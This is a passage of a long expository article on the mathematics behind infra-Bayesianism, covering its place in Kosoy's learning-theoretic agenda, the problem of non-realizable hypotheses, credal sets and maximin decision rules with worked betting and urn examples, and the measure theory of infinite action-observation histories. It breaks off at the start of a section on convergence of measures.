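# The mathematics behind infra-Bayesianism: measure theory, convex analysis and learning theory

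## What infra-Bayesianism is for and the setting it works in

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of complete descriptions of the world, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. An infra-Bayesian agent may hold hypotheses that leave parts of the world unspecified, and it judges a course of action by the worst result that a hypothesis allows. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, presented the theory in a series of online posts in August 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with fleshing out the proofs and writing everything up.

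Infra-Bayesianism is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Kosoy first described in 2018 and revised in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design is aligned with its users' goals. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. AIXI does well on average over a large collection of possible worlds. Kosoy also wants a frequentist guarantee, meaning a bound on performance that holds in each world separately, because an agent is only ever in one. Infra-Bayesianism is one of three ways she lists to get such guarantees when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world. Readers often treat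 infra-Bayesianism as the whole agenda, but Kosoy considers this a mistake.

Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where she works with Appel. Her funding proposal for the group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, includes infra-Bayesianism in the study of several interacting agents. It also proposes separate work on how learners exploit structure in the world and on agents that reason about their own computations. Her newest conference paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026), also uses hypotheses that permit several outcomes, in a prediction problem where the learner may name more than one label.

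### The agent and its environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and seeing what happens. Suppose an agent is using a machine with two levers. At each step it takes an action, such as pulling the left lever, and receives an observation, which is either a token or nothing. A history is a finite sequence of these action-observation pairs, such as (right, nothing), (left, token). A destiny is an infinite sequence of them, such as (left, token) repeated forever.

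An environment is a rule that takes the history so far and the next action and returns a probability for each observation. For example, a machine's left lever might drop a token with probability 0.9 and its right lever with probability 0.5, whatever happened before. Because the rule can depend on the whole history, an environment could also be a machine that drops a token only when the agent switches levers. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every history. "Pull right once, then left forever" is a policy. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. With this policy and the first machine, the history "right, nothing, left, token" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

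Reward puts a number on what the agent gets, here 1 for a token and 0 for nothing. To compare destinies one needs a total that stays finite, so the theory discounts: it picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … at

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a token at every step is worth 1 and a single token at the first step is worth 0.01. The agent is more patient when γ is closer to 1.

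The agent does not know which machine it faces. Its hypothesis class is the set of environments it considers. For instance, the class might contain the machine above and its mirror image, in which the right lever is the good one. Its prior is a probability distribution over that class, such as one half for each machine.

Regret measures the reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment. In its basic form, the regret of a policy in an environment is the highest expected total reward that any policy could get there, minus that policy's own expected total reward. On the original machine, the best policy pulls left forever and earns 0.9. Pulling right forever earns 0.5, a regret of 0.4. Pulling right once and left afterwards has a regret of only 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 at γ = 0.99, so a patient agent loses little by experimenting. Averaging regret over the prior gives the Bayesian regret. "Always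 left" has regret 0 on the original machine and 0.4 on its mirror image, so its Bayesian regret is 0.2. An agent that learns should do well on both machines, and "always left" does not.

### Why a small agent cannot assume realizability

All of this works best under realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. When the class of hypotheses is countable, the prior is also said to contain a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins by which a Bayesian agent's predictions eventually match the true probabilities of its future observations, as long as it keeps to the same policy. The agent may still stay wrong forever about actions it never takes. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, the theorem does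 not apply and the predictions may never become accurate.

An agent smaller than its world is in that position. To use a hypothesis, a Bayesian agent has to compute its predictions and plan with them, so in practice it can only use hypotheses it has enough computing power to run. But the world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents more complex than it, so an exact model of the world would take more computation than the agent has. Gelb calls this irreflexivity, and quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

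More computing power does not solve the problem. AIXI considers all computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses do not include a world containing a second AIXI. If two equally powerful agents, Alice and Bob, each try to predict the other by simulation, the simulation never ends. To avoid this, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed that every agent consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about agents with access to the same device. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, many reflective oracles exist and all the agents have to use the same one, so somebody must have coordinated their designs beforehand.

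Learning may not always require simulation. A commenter on Gelb's essay offered a counterexample in which an unknown function labels every graph with either the size of its largest clique (a set of points all connected to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no connections among them). Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number in general. But the learner can identify the function with one query, by submitting a graph of n points that are all connected to one another. The label is n in the clique case and 1 in the other. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that a hypothesis class which people can specify and an agent can feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the universe. No theorem backs this judgement about practice, but it is hard to dispute for the physical world. Even in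 the graph example, a learner that has identified the function still cannot predict most labels.

Learning theory has tools for the nonrealizable case in classification and sequence prediction. Diffractor and Vanessa found few comparable results for reinforcement learning. Even for a Bayesian who only observes, the best result they found was a theorem of Shalizi's that requires ergodicity, roughly meaning that long-run averages in the true environment converge.

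### Two coins and a sequence in blocks

A small example shows what goes wrong. A Bayesian watches a sequence of coin flips and starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 1/4 and that it lands heads with probability 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

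Now suppose the true sequence runs in blocks that double in length: 10 heads, 20 tails, 40 heads, 80 tails, and so on. After the first block, the surplus of heads is 10 and the posterior odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of the heads-leaning coin. The agent therefore gives the next flip a probability of almost exactly 3/4 of landing heads, but the next 20 flips are tails. The first ten tails bring the odds back to even, and the other ten bring them to 59,049 to 1 in favour of the tails-leaning coin. After the next 40 heads, the odds are 3³⁰ to 1, about 200 trillion to 1, in favour of the heads-leaning coin, and 80 tails follow. The posterior never settles, and the agent's confidence at the end of each block grows without limit, although both hypotheses are false.

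The harm depends on how the agent uses its beliefs. In the long run it favours the wrong side for about the first third of each block, so by the end of each block it has been right on about two flips in three, which is better than guessing. But suppose someone offers it a bet on every flip. The agent picks a side, wins 1.10 dollars if right and loses 3 dollars if wrong. When it gives its side a probability of 3/4, it expects to gain 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.075 dollars, so it accepts except on the few flips when its odds are near even. Its actual average, measured at the ends of blocks, is close to (2/3) × 1.10 − (1/3) × 3, a loss of about 27 cents a flip.

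Adding more coins does not help. Gelb's version of the example allows every bias and makes all of them equally likely. This leads to Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next flip lands heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If heads and tails alternate, the rule converges to 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation even though the prior is still wrong. With doubling blocks, it swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever and favours the wrong side at the start of each new block. Adding the doubling pattern itself to the hypotheses would restore realizability. That is easy for a sequence this simple, but the argument from irreflexivity rules it out for a world that contains the agent.

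### A bet against a better predictor

The coin sequence does not depend on the agent, but Gelb also describes a thought experiment in which the environment does. It is a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money. The four combinations of answers to two yes-no questions each have probability 1/4. A predictor, Omega, knows the answers, foresees how the agent would bet on either question, and chooses which one to ask. The agent may bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

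Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet does not influence the true answer. Whichever question he hears, yes or no must then have a probability of at least 1/2, so one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, and Bob always bets. But his bets would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time Omega asks a question that Bob gets wrong, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Bob still bets even if he suspects Omega, because one side of the bet looks good as long as his probability for "yes" does not depend on how he bets. To decline, he would need a hypothesis on which betting yes tends to make the answer no and betting no tends to make it yes, which is an odd causal structure.

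Ingrid is infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis is the set of all distributions that agree on the answers but differ in how Omega selects the question. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, her expectation is again −0.475 dollars under a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Every other pair of bets also has a negative expectation under some distribution in the set. Betting on only one question is slightly worse, because Omega can ask it exactly when she would lose, which makes her expectation −0.50 dollars. Declining gives 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines under the worst-case rule.

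Bob wins a quarter of the time, so in a single round he loses only in expectation, but over many rounds his loss becomes practically certain. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) make the distinction between certain and expected loss precise in a related model of betting. In their model, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule never accepts a package of bets that loses in every state, even if its model of the evidence is wrong. To avoid packages that lose in expectation under every state, it also needs the correct model of how the evidence arises. Bob has no such model of how Omega picks questions.

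The example also depends on Omega's ability to foresee the bets. If Bob chose his side by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict, he would be right half the time on either question and earn 5 cents a round, more than Ingrid gets by declining. Bayesian theory allows the toss but gives Bob no reason to prefer it, because he always expects the better side to do at least as well as a random one. Diffractor and Vanessa restrict agents to deterministic policies partly because it is a strong assumption that an agent has a private source of randomness that the rest of the world can never read. Ingrid's caution would also make her forgo 5 cents a round against a harmless questioner who picks at random, until she had learned that the questioner was harmless.

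### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The proposed remedy is to let a hypothesis constrain the world without fully describing it. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may come from a process the agent can't predict, but a Bayesian still has to assign them probabilities. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead the set of all probability distributions under which every other bit is 0, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. Such a set is called a credal set in imprecise probability. The agent plans as if an adversary, called Murphy, picked the distribution in the set that is worst for it. If every other bit in the real stream is 0, the agent can expect at least the reward it planned for, and usually more, because the real world is seldom the worst case.

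The block sequence shows how useful such a hypothesis can be. The constraint "every run of heads or tails lasts at least ten flips" is true and short, though it does not predict when a run will end. Given this constraint, an agent that always bets on a repeat of the last outcome makes at most one mistake in every ten flips. It earns an average of at least 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.69 dollars a flip on the bets that ruined the Bayesian.

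This approach still requires a form of realizability, since the true world must satisfy one of the agent's constraints. If runs of three flips occurred, the guarantee would no longer hold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this assumption "much weaker and more realistic". That is fair, but it leaves open whether useful constraints on a world as rich as ours can be easy to state and compute. If they had to be nearly as detailed as a full description of the world, the old problem would return.

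The other two routes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* keep the fully specified hypotheses. One uses priors that favour simple hypotheses to try to get stronger guarantees. The other, agnostic learning, allows a loss that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy argues for infra-Bayesianism partly on the grounds that it can handle environments that, like Omega, respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. She does not see how to do this with either of the other routes.

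To make the remedy precise, the theory draws on several branches of mathematics:

| Branch | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Measure theory and topology | Probability distributions over destinies, and conditions under which a best policy exists |
| Imprecise probability | Credal sets and worst-case expectations |
| Convex analysis | Infradistributions, which generalise credal sets so that updating works, and the duality between a set of measures and the worst-case values it gives |
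| Game theory | The reading of worst-case choice as a zero-sum game against Murphy |
| Statistical learning theory | Regret bounds, and criteria for which hypothesis classes an agent can learn |
| Computational complexity | The argument against realizability, and the cost of running a learning algorithm |
| Decision theory | Test problems in which the environment predicts the agent's policy |

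## Credal sets and worst-case expectation

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. Urn I has 50 of each colour, and urn II has an unknown mixture. A subject prices four bets that each pay $100 if won. Bets A and B are on drawing red and black, respectively, from urn I, and bets C and D are on drawing red and black from urn II. People usually give A and B the same price and C and D the same price, but they price C and D lower.

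In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy shows that no prior fits these prices. If the subject assigns probability q to drawing red from urn II, bet C is worth 100q dollars and bet D is worth 100(1 − q) dollars, so their prices add up to 100. The prices of A and B add up to 100 for the same reason. But if A and B each cost more than either C or D, the two sums cannot be equal.

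This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is equally valuable, but dropping that assumption doesn't let a Bayesian account for the usual choices. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, distinguishes risk aversion from ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. But all four of Ellsberg's bets have the same prizes, and for any q, at least one of the two colors in urn II has a probability of at least 1/2. A Bayesian must therefore find C or D at least as good as A.

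Suppose the subject believes only that q lies between 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t, where 0 < t ≤ 1/2, and prices each bet by its worst expected payoff. Bets C and D are then each worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars. With t = 0.1, that is $40 each, while A and B stay at $50. This matches the usual answers, but it doesn't show that people are right to choose this way.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

The interval for q is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. With infinitely many outcomes, convergence needs a separate definition, so we assume for now that the number of outcomes is finite.

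Let f be a function that gives a number to each outcome, such as a reward. Its lower and upper expectations over a credal set κ are

L(f) = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all μ in κ,

U(f) = the maximum of E_μ[f] over all μ in κ.

Negating f swaps the best and worst cases, so U(f) = −L(−f). Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the action whose reward has the highest lower expectation. If κ contains a single distribution, this is ordinary Bayesian choice. If κ contains every distribution, L(f) is the smallest value of f.

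Requiring κ to be closed and convex does not change a maximin agent's choices. Let S be any non-empty set of distributions, let κ be its closed convex hull (the smallest closed convex set containing it), and let m be the greatest lower bound of E_μ[f] over S. The expectation of a mixture of members of S is a weighted average of their expectations, so it is at least m. Expectations vary continuously with the distribution, so the same bound holds for limits of such mixtures. The lower expectation over κ is therefore at least m, and it is also at most m because κ contains S. An agent that knows a coin has a bias of either 1/4 or 3/4 can thus act as if every bias in between were also possible.

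The hull can still lose information that matters for other purposes. In an example of Quaeghebeur's, two variables are independent, the first is 0 with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5, and the second is "−" with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. An equal mixture of the case where both probabilities are lowest and the case where both are highest gives the pair (0, −) a probability of 0.2. Under this mixture, the first variable is 0 with probability 1/2 and the second is "−" with probability 3/8. The product of these is 0.1875, so the variables are no longer independent.

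With two outcomes, 0 and 1, the lower expectation has a simple formula. Let p = P(1) lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and write f₀ and f₁ for the values of f. The expectation is f₀ + p(f₁ − f₀), a straight line in p, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. It is (3f₀ + f₁)/4 when f₁ is larger and (f₀ + 3f₁)/4 when f₀ is larger. Both cases fit into

L(f) = (f₀ + f₁)/2 − |f₁ − f₀|/4.

This is the expectation under a fair coin minus a quarter of the gap between the two payoffs. A bet that pays $100 on heads is worth $25, and so is the same bet on tails, but the two together pay $100 for certain and are worth $100. Lower expectations do not add up the way ordinary expectations do, because one bet can pay off when the other loses.

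### Prices that make sense together

The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of imprecise probability on buying and selling prices. As *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) presents it, the lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price the agent will pay for it (strictly, the least upper bound of such prices). The upper prevision is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. If P(1) is between 1/4 and 3/4, the agent will buy a bet that pays $100 on outcome 1 for up to $25 and sell it for $75 or more. At prices in between, it need not trade. Bruno de Finetti's older theory gives each gamble one fair price, at which the agent will both buy and sell.

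Some sets of prices are unreasonable because they guarantee a loss. An agent that pays $60 for a bet returning $100 on red and $60 for a bet returning $100 on black spends $120 to receive $100. Other prices avoid a sure loss but are inconsistent with one another. Suppose an agent pays up to $25 for $100 on red, but only up to $30 for a gamble that pays $100 on red and $20 on black. That gamble is equivalent to $20 in cash plus 0.8 of the red bet, so the agent's own prices make it worth at least 20 + 0.8 × 25 = $40. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes the general correction, called natural extension, which raises each price to the highest one that the agent's other prices support.

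Prices free of both faults are coherent. When L assigns a price to every gamble on a finite set of outcomes, coherence comes down to three axioms:

- L(f) is at least the smallest value of f.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for every number λ ≥ 0.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The lower expectation L over any credal set satisfies all three. The last holds because, under the distribution that is worst for f + g, the expectation of f is at least L(f) and the expectation of g is at least L(g), so L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

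Every coherent lower prevision L also comes from a credal set, namely the set of all distributions μ with E_μ[f] ≥ L(f) for every f. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) gives this as an envelope theorem, which says that a lower prevision is coherent exactly when it is the minimum of a set of ordinary expectations. On a finite set of outcomes, different credal sets also give different prices. If μ belongs to one credal set but not to another, a hyperplane separates μ from the other set. This hyperplane defines a gamble whose expectation is lower under μ than under any member of the other set, so the gamble has a different price under each set. An agent can therefore store its uncertainty as either a set of distributions or a list of prices without losing information.

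### Axioms for maximin

Coherence constrains prices, but it does not require the agent to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) derive this rule from preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The preferences are over acts, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. Acts can be mixed. For example, an equal mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's lottery and g's lottery. Gilboa and Schmeidler impose six axioms on these preferences.

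1. Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act h to the same mixture of g with h.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
4. Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
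5. Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as f.
6. Non-degeneracy: the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if, for some utility function and credal set, it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth axiom makes the credal set unique.

Certainty-independence weakens the standard independence axiom, which allows h to be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler identify the standard axiom with the sure-thing principle, Leonard Savage's requirement that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they give the same result. Ellsberg's urns show why they weaken it. Suppose a subject is indifferent between bets C and D. An equal mixture of C and D wins with probability 1/2 whichever ball is drawn, so it is as good as bet A, while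 mixing D with itself gives D. Full independence would therefore make the subject indifferent between A and D, and most people are not. Mixing with a constant act doesn't hedge a bet in this way, so these preferences are consistent with certainty-independence.

The proof turns preferences into a function that assigns a value to each utility payoff, and shows that this function obeys the coherence axioms. Then, for any payoff b with a positive value, Gilboa and Schmeidler separate two convex sets by a hyperplane. One contains all payoffs whose value is greater than 1. The other contains mixtures of payoffs that don't exceed 1 in any state and payoffs that don't exceed b divided by its value in any state. The hyperplane yields a probability distribution under which b's expectation equals its value and every other payoff's expectation is at least its value. The credal set is the closed convex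 hull of these distributions for all such b.

How far this justifies maximin depends on the fifth axiom. If the axiom is reversed, so that the agent dislikes hedging, the same argument gives an agent that ranks acts by their highest expected utility over the credal set. The credal set comes from the agent's preferences, so it may reflect caution as well as evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention another interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem and the rule is Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. This is closer to the infra-Bayesian use, where a hypothesis specifies the set before the agent has any preferences between policies.

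### Why tossing a coin can help

Suppose an agent has to guess the colour of the ball from urn II and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. It knows nothing about the contents, so its credal set contains every distribution. The lower expectation of guessing red is 0, because all the balls may be black, and guessing black does no better. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its guess, its expected reward is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q.

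A Bayesian, like Bob in his bets against Omega, never expects to gain by randomising. A maximin agent can gain here because no single distribution is bad for both red and black. In game theory terms, the agent plays a zero-sum game against Murphy. The minimax theorem says that, when both sides can randomise, the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee equals the lowest expected reward Murphy can hold the agent to, even if the agent knows Murphy's strategy.

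The gain disappears if Murphy can see the coin before choosing the ball. This is a reason infra-Bayesianism restricts itself to deterministic policies. Kosoy points out that the restriction loses no generality, since "toss a fair coin and guess accordingly" can itself count as a decision.

### Other rules for the same credal set

Troffaes compares several decision rules on one example. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent must choose one of six options. The table adds each option's lower and upper expectation and its largest regret. An option's regret under a distribution is the difference between its expected payoff and that of the best option under the same distribution.

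| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

A maximin agent picks option 5. It gains 0.07 over option 3 in the worst case and gives up 0.35 in the best.

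The Hurwicz rule scores an option by t times its lower expectation plus (1 − t) times its upper expectation, for a fixed t between 0 and 1. Here it selects option 2 when t is below 1/7, option 3 when t is between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 5 when t is above 5/6. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz was less interested in this formula than in the family of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases.

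Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, again option 5. If option 2 is removed, the largest regret falls to 0.10 for option 3 but only to 0.45 for option 5, so the agent switches to option 3, even though it was not going to take option 2. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule never switch in this way because they score each option separately.

Two further rules may leave several options, so an agent using either one needs some other way to choose among them. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, which here means options 1, 2 and 3. Maximality discards an option only if a single alternative has a higher expectation under every distribution, so it also keeps option 5. Both rules have the attractive property that narrower beliefs leave fewer options, whereas a maximin agent usually picks one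 option even in complete ignorance.

Maximin chooses option 5, which is not E-admissible because it is not the best option under any probability of heads. Randomising removes this problem. If the agent takes option 2 with probability 1/5 and option 3 with probability 4/5, its expected payoff is 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is always more than option 5 gives. This mixture is the maximin choice once the agent may randomise, and it is E-admissible because options 2 and 3 tie for best when heads has probability 2/5.

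E-admissibility also depends on whether the credal set is convex, while maximin does not. If the coin's bias can only be 0.28 or 0.70, option 3 is not the best choice under either value, so it is not E-admissible. It becomes E-admissible again if the bias can also take any value in between.

Troffaes and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) both report that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued for E-admissibility over maximin in multi-step problems. An agent that conditions a credal set on evidence may no longer want to follow its original plan. Halpern and a co-author attribute this to a change in what the imagined opponent knows when he picks the distribution.

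### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Walley thought maximin too conservative, according to *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011). A maximin agent that knows nothing about an event would decline a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens, because its credal set includes a distribution under which the event is impossible. One reader of the infra-Bayesian posts objected that nobody picks policies by how well they do in the worst case, in which a person has a stroke within seconds.

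Kosoy replies that the agent applies the worst-case rule only within each hypothesis. It also has a prior over many hypotheses, and it scores a policy by averaging the policy's lower expectations under that prior. One of these hypotheses can set a low upper bound on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. In her view, infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only about what the agent does not know and cannot learn.

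A repeated bet shows how much this helps. In each round an agent may stake $40 for a chance at $100. Under one hypothesis, the winning probability can be anything. Under a second, favourable hypothesis, it is at least 1/2 in every round, whatever happened before. The worst-case expected result of a bet is a loss of $40 under the first hypothesis and a gain of $10 under the second, so in a single round the agent bets only if its prior on the favourable hypothesis is above 0.8.

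With 1,000 rounds, the agent can bet every time and stop for good once another loss would put it more than $800 down. If the favourable hypothesis is true, the chance of ever stopping is below 0.2 per cent and the agent expects to gain at least about $9,980. Otherwise it loses at most $800. This policy beats never betting if the favourable hypothesis has a prior above about 0.074, so a maximin agent with a long future is willing to experiment.

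Credal sets can also narrow as data come in. Quaeghebeur gives a rule that adds s imaginary observations of unknown colour to the n real ones. After drawing red, green, red, white and white, with s = 2, the probability that the next ball is black or white lies between 2/7 and 4/7. After 500 draws with 200 whites and no blacks, it would lie between 0.398 and 0.402. The rule assumes that the order of the draws is irrelevant, so it would fail on a sequence that runs in ever longer blocks.

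The reply is weaker when the agent cannot experiment. If it makes only one irreversible decision, the threshold of 0.8 applies again. The word "unknowable" is also too strong, because the agent is pessimistic about anything its hypotheses leave open, even if it could be learned. Suppose that the winning probability is always 3/4 and that the agent could take a sure $20 instead of betting. Betting would earn $35 a round on average, but an agent with only the two hypotheses above values a bet at $10 at most, so it takes the $20 every round. It could have learned the true probability from experience if any of its hypotheses had included it.

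The agent's choice also depends on whether a danger is one possibility within a hypothesis or a separate hypothesis. Suppose a meteor may be about to strike. Working is worth 0.9 if it misses and 0.01 if it hits, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.3 and 0.02. If a single credal set allows both a certain hit and a certain miss, the maximin agent says goodbye, because the worst case is then 0.02 rather than 0.01. If the hit and the miss are separate hypotheses, each with prior probability one half, the agent works, because working has an expected value of 0.455, against 0.16 for saying goodbye. Kosoy's reply applies to the second agent but not the first, so whoever designs the hypotheses still has to decide which dangers get probabilities.

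Her other reply is that the Hurwicz rule reduces to maximin. Let a* be the action the Hurwicz rule picks for a credal set κ, and let μ* be the distribution in κ that is best for a*. Form a new credal set by replacing every μ in κ with the mixture tμ + (1 − t)μ*. The lower expectation of any action over the new set is t times its lower expectation over κ plus (1 − t) times its expectation under μ*. This is at most the action's Hurwicz score, with equality for a*. Since a* has the highest Hurwicz score, it is also a maximin choice for the new set.

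In the coin example with t = 1/2, the Hurwicz rule picks option 3, whose best distribution gives heads a probability of 0.70. In the new set, the probability of heads ranges from 0.49 to 0.70, and a maximin agent with that set also picks option 3, with a value of 2.49.

The proof is correct, but it does little to answer the charge of pessimism. One has to know the Hurwicz choice before building the new set, which changes with the rewards and the options. No fixed set could work for every decision, because a Hurwicz agent with t below 1/2 values Ellsberg's bet C above a sure $50. This violates uncertainty aversion, so by Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem the agent is not a maximin agent. The smaller set may also leave out the truth. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.3, option 3 has an expected payoff of 2.3, below the promised 2.49, and the worst-case guarantee that made maximin attractive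 no longer holds. Kosoy's point is that someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule can get its choices from maximin, often without making the prior much more complicated. She does not offer the reduction as a defence of the rule.

She has also proposed judging decision rules by whether an agent can learn under them. An agent can learn a class of hypotheses if a single family of policies comes close to the best achievable value on every hypothesis in the class as the agent grows more patient. Maximin passes this test on some natural classes. A rule that adds the worst-case values of two different reward functions fails in general. But the Hurwicz rule also passes, as do rules that treat Murphy as a helper, so the test alone cannot single out maximin. Whether any other kind of continuous rule passes is an open problem.

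## Probability measures on infinite histories

The coins and urns of the previous section have finitely many outcomes, but an agent's hypotheses are about destinies. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, the second post in Gelb's series, uses Cantor's diagonal argument to show that no list can contain every destiny if there are at least two actions or two observations. Nor can one define a distribution by assigning a probability to each destiny. If a fair coin decides every observation, every destiny has probability zero, so these probabilities do not determine the distribution.

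One might avoid the difficulty by stopping after N steps. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from time N onwards contributes at most

(1 − γ)(γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + …) = γᴺ

to the discounted total. With γ = 0.99, ignoring all but the first 1,000 steps changes the total by less than 0.00005. But with γ = 0.9999 the same accuracy takes about 100,000 steps, and learning theory asks what happens as γ approaches 1. No single cutoff works for every γ, so the theory uses infinite sequences and cuts them off only inside proofs.

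### The space of destinies

The distance between two different destinies is γᵗ, where t is the first time at which they differ, counting the first step as time 0. A destiny has distance 0 from itself. With γ = 1/2, destinies that differ at the first step are 1 apart, and destinies that agree on the first ten steps are at most 1/1024 apart.

If γ is also the agent's discount factor, the total discounted rewards of two destinies never differ by more than the distance between them, so discounted reward is a 1-Lipschitz function. Two destinies that agree before time t earn the same rewards until then, and their discounted totals therefore differ by at most γᵗ. A different γ would change the distances but not which sequences of destinies converge.

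A cylinder set consists of all destinies that begin with a given history. With two actions and two observations, there are 4ⁿ cylinders for histories of length n. The open sets are the unions of cylinders. For example, "a token appears at some point" is open because it is the union of all cylinders whose history contains a token. Each cylinder is also closed, because its complement is the union of the other cylinders for histories of the same length.

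Events are the members of the Borel σ-algebra, the smallest collection that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. It includes events that cannot be decided from any finite history. For example, "tokens appear infinitely often" is an event because it is the intersection, over all m, of the open sets "a token appears after time m".

When the sets of actions and observations are finite, the space of destinies is compact, which for a metric space means that every sequence has a convergent subsequence. Any sequence of destinies has infinitely many terms that share a first step, because there are only finitely many possible first steps. Among those, infinitely many share a second step, and so on. The shared steps form a destiny, and a subsequence converges to it. With infinitely many possible observations, the space may not be compact, since destinies that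 all start with different observations are at distance 1 from one another.

### From a policy and an environment to one measure

A policy and an environment together give each history a probability, which is the product of the conditional probabilities of its actions and observations. This is also the probability of the history's cylinder. These probabilities are consistent because the probabilities of all one-step extensions of a history add up to the probability of that history.

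*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses Carathéodory's extension theorem to extend the probabilities from cylinders to all events. The theorem requires the probabilities to add up even when a cylinder splits into infinitely many smaller ones. By compactness, if disjoint cylinders cover a given cylinder, finitely many of them already cover it, so an infinite split never occurs. Exactly one probability measure on destinies then agrees with the probabilities of all histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives the same conclusion for infinite sets of actions and observations, without compactness, as long as each step's probabilities depend measurably on the history.

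Suppose an agent pulls right once and then left forever on the earlier two-lever machine, which gives a token with probability 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right. The probability of seeing no token in the first n steps is 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹. This tends to zero as n grows, so "no token ever appears" has probability zero, even though every finite run of failures has positive probability.

### When two measures are close

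A credal set has to be closed, so the theory needs a definition of convergence for distributions over destinies. The two main candidates differ sharply.

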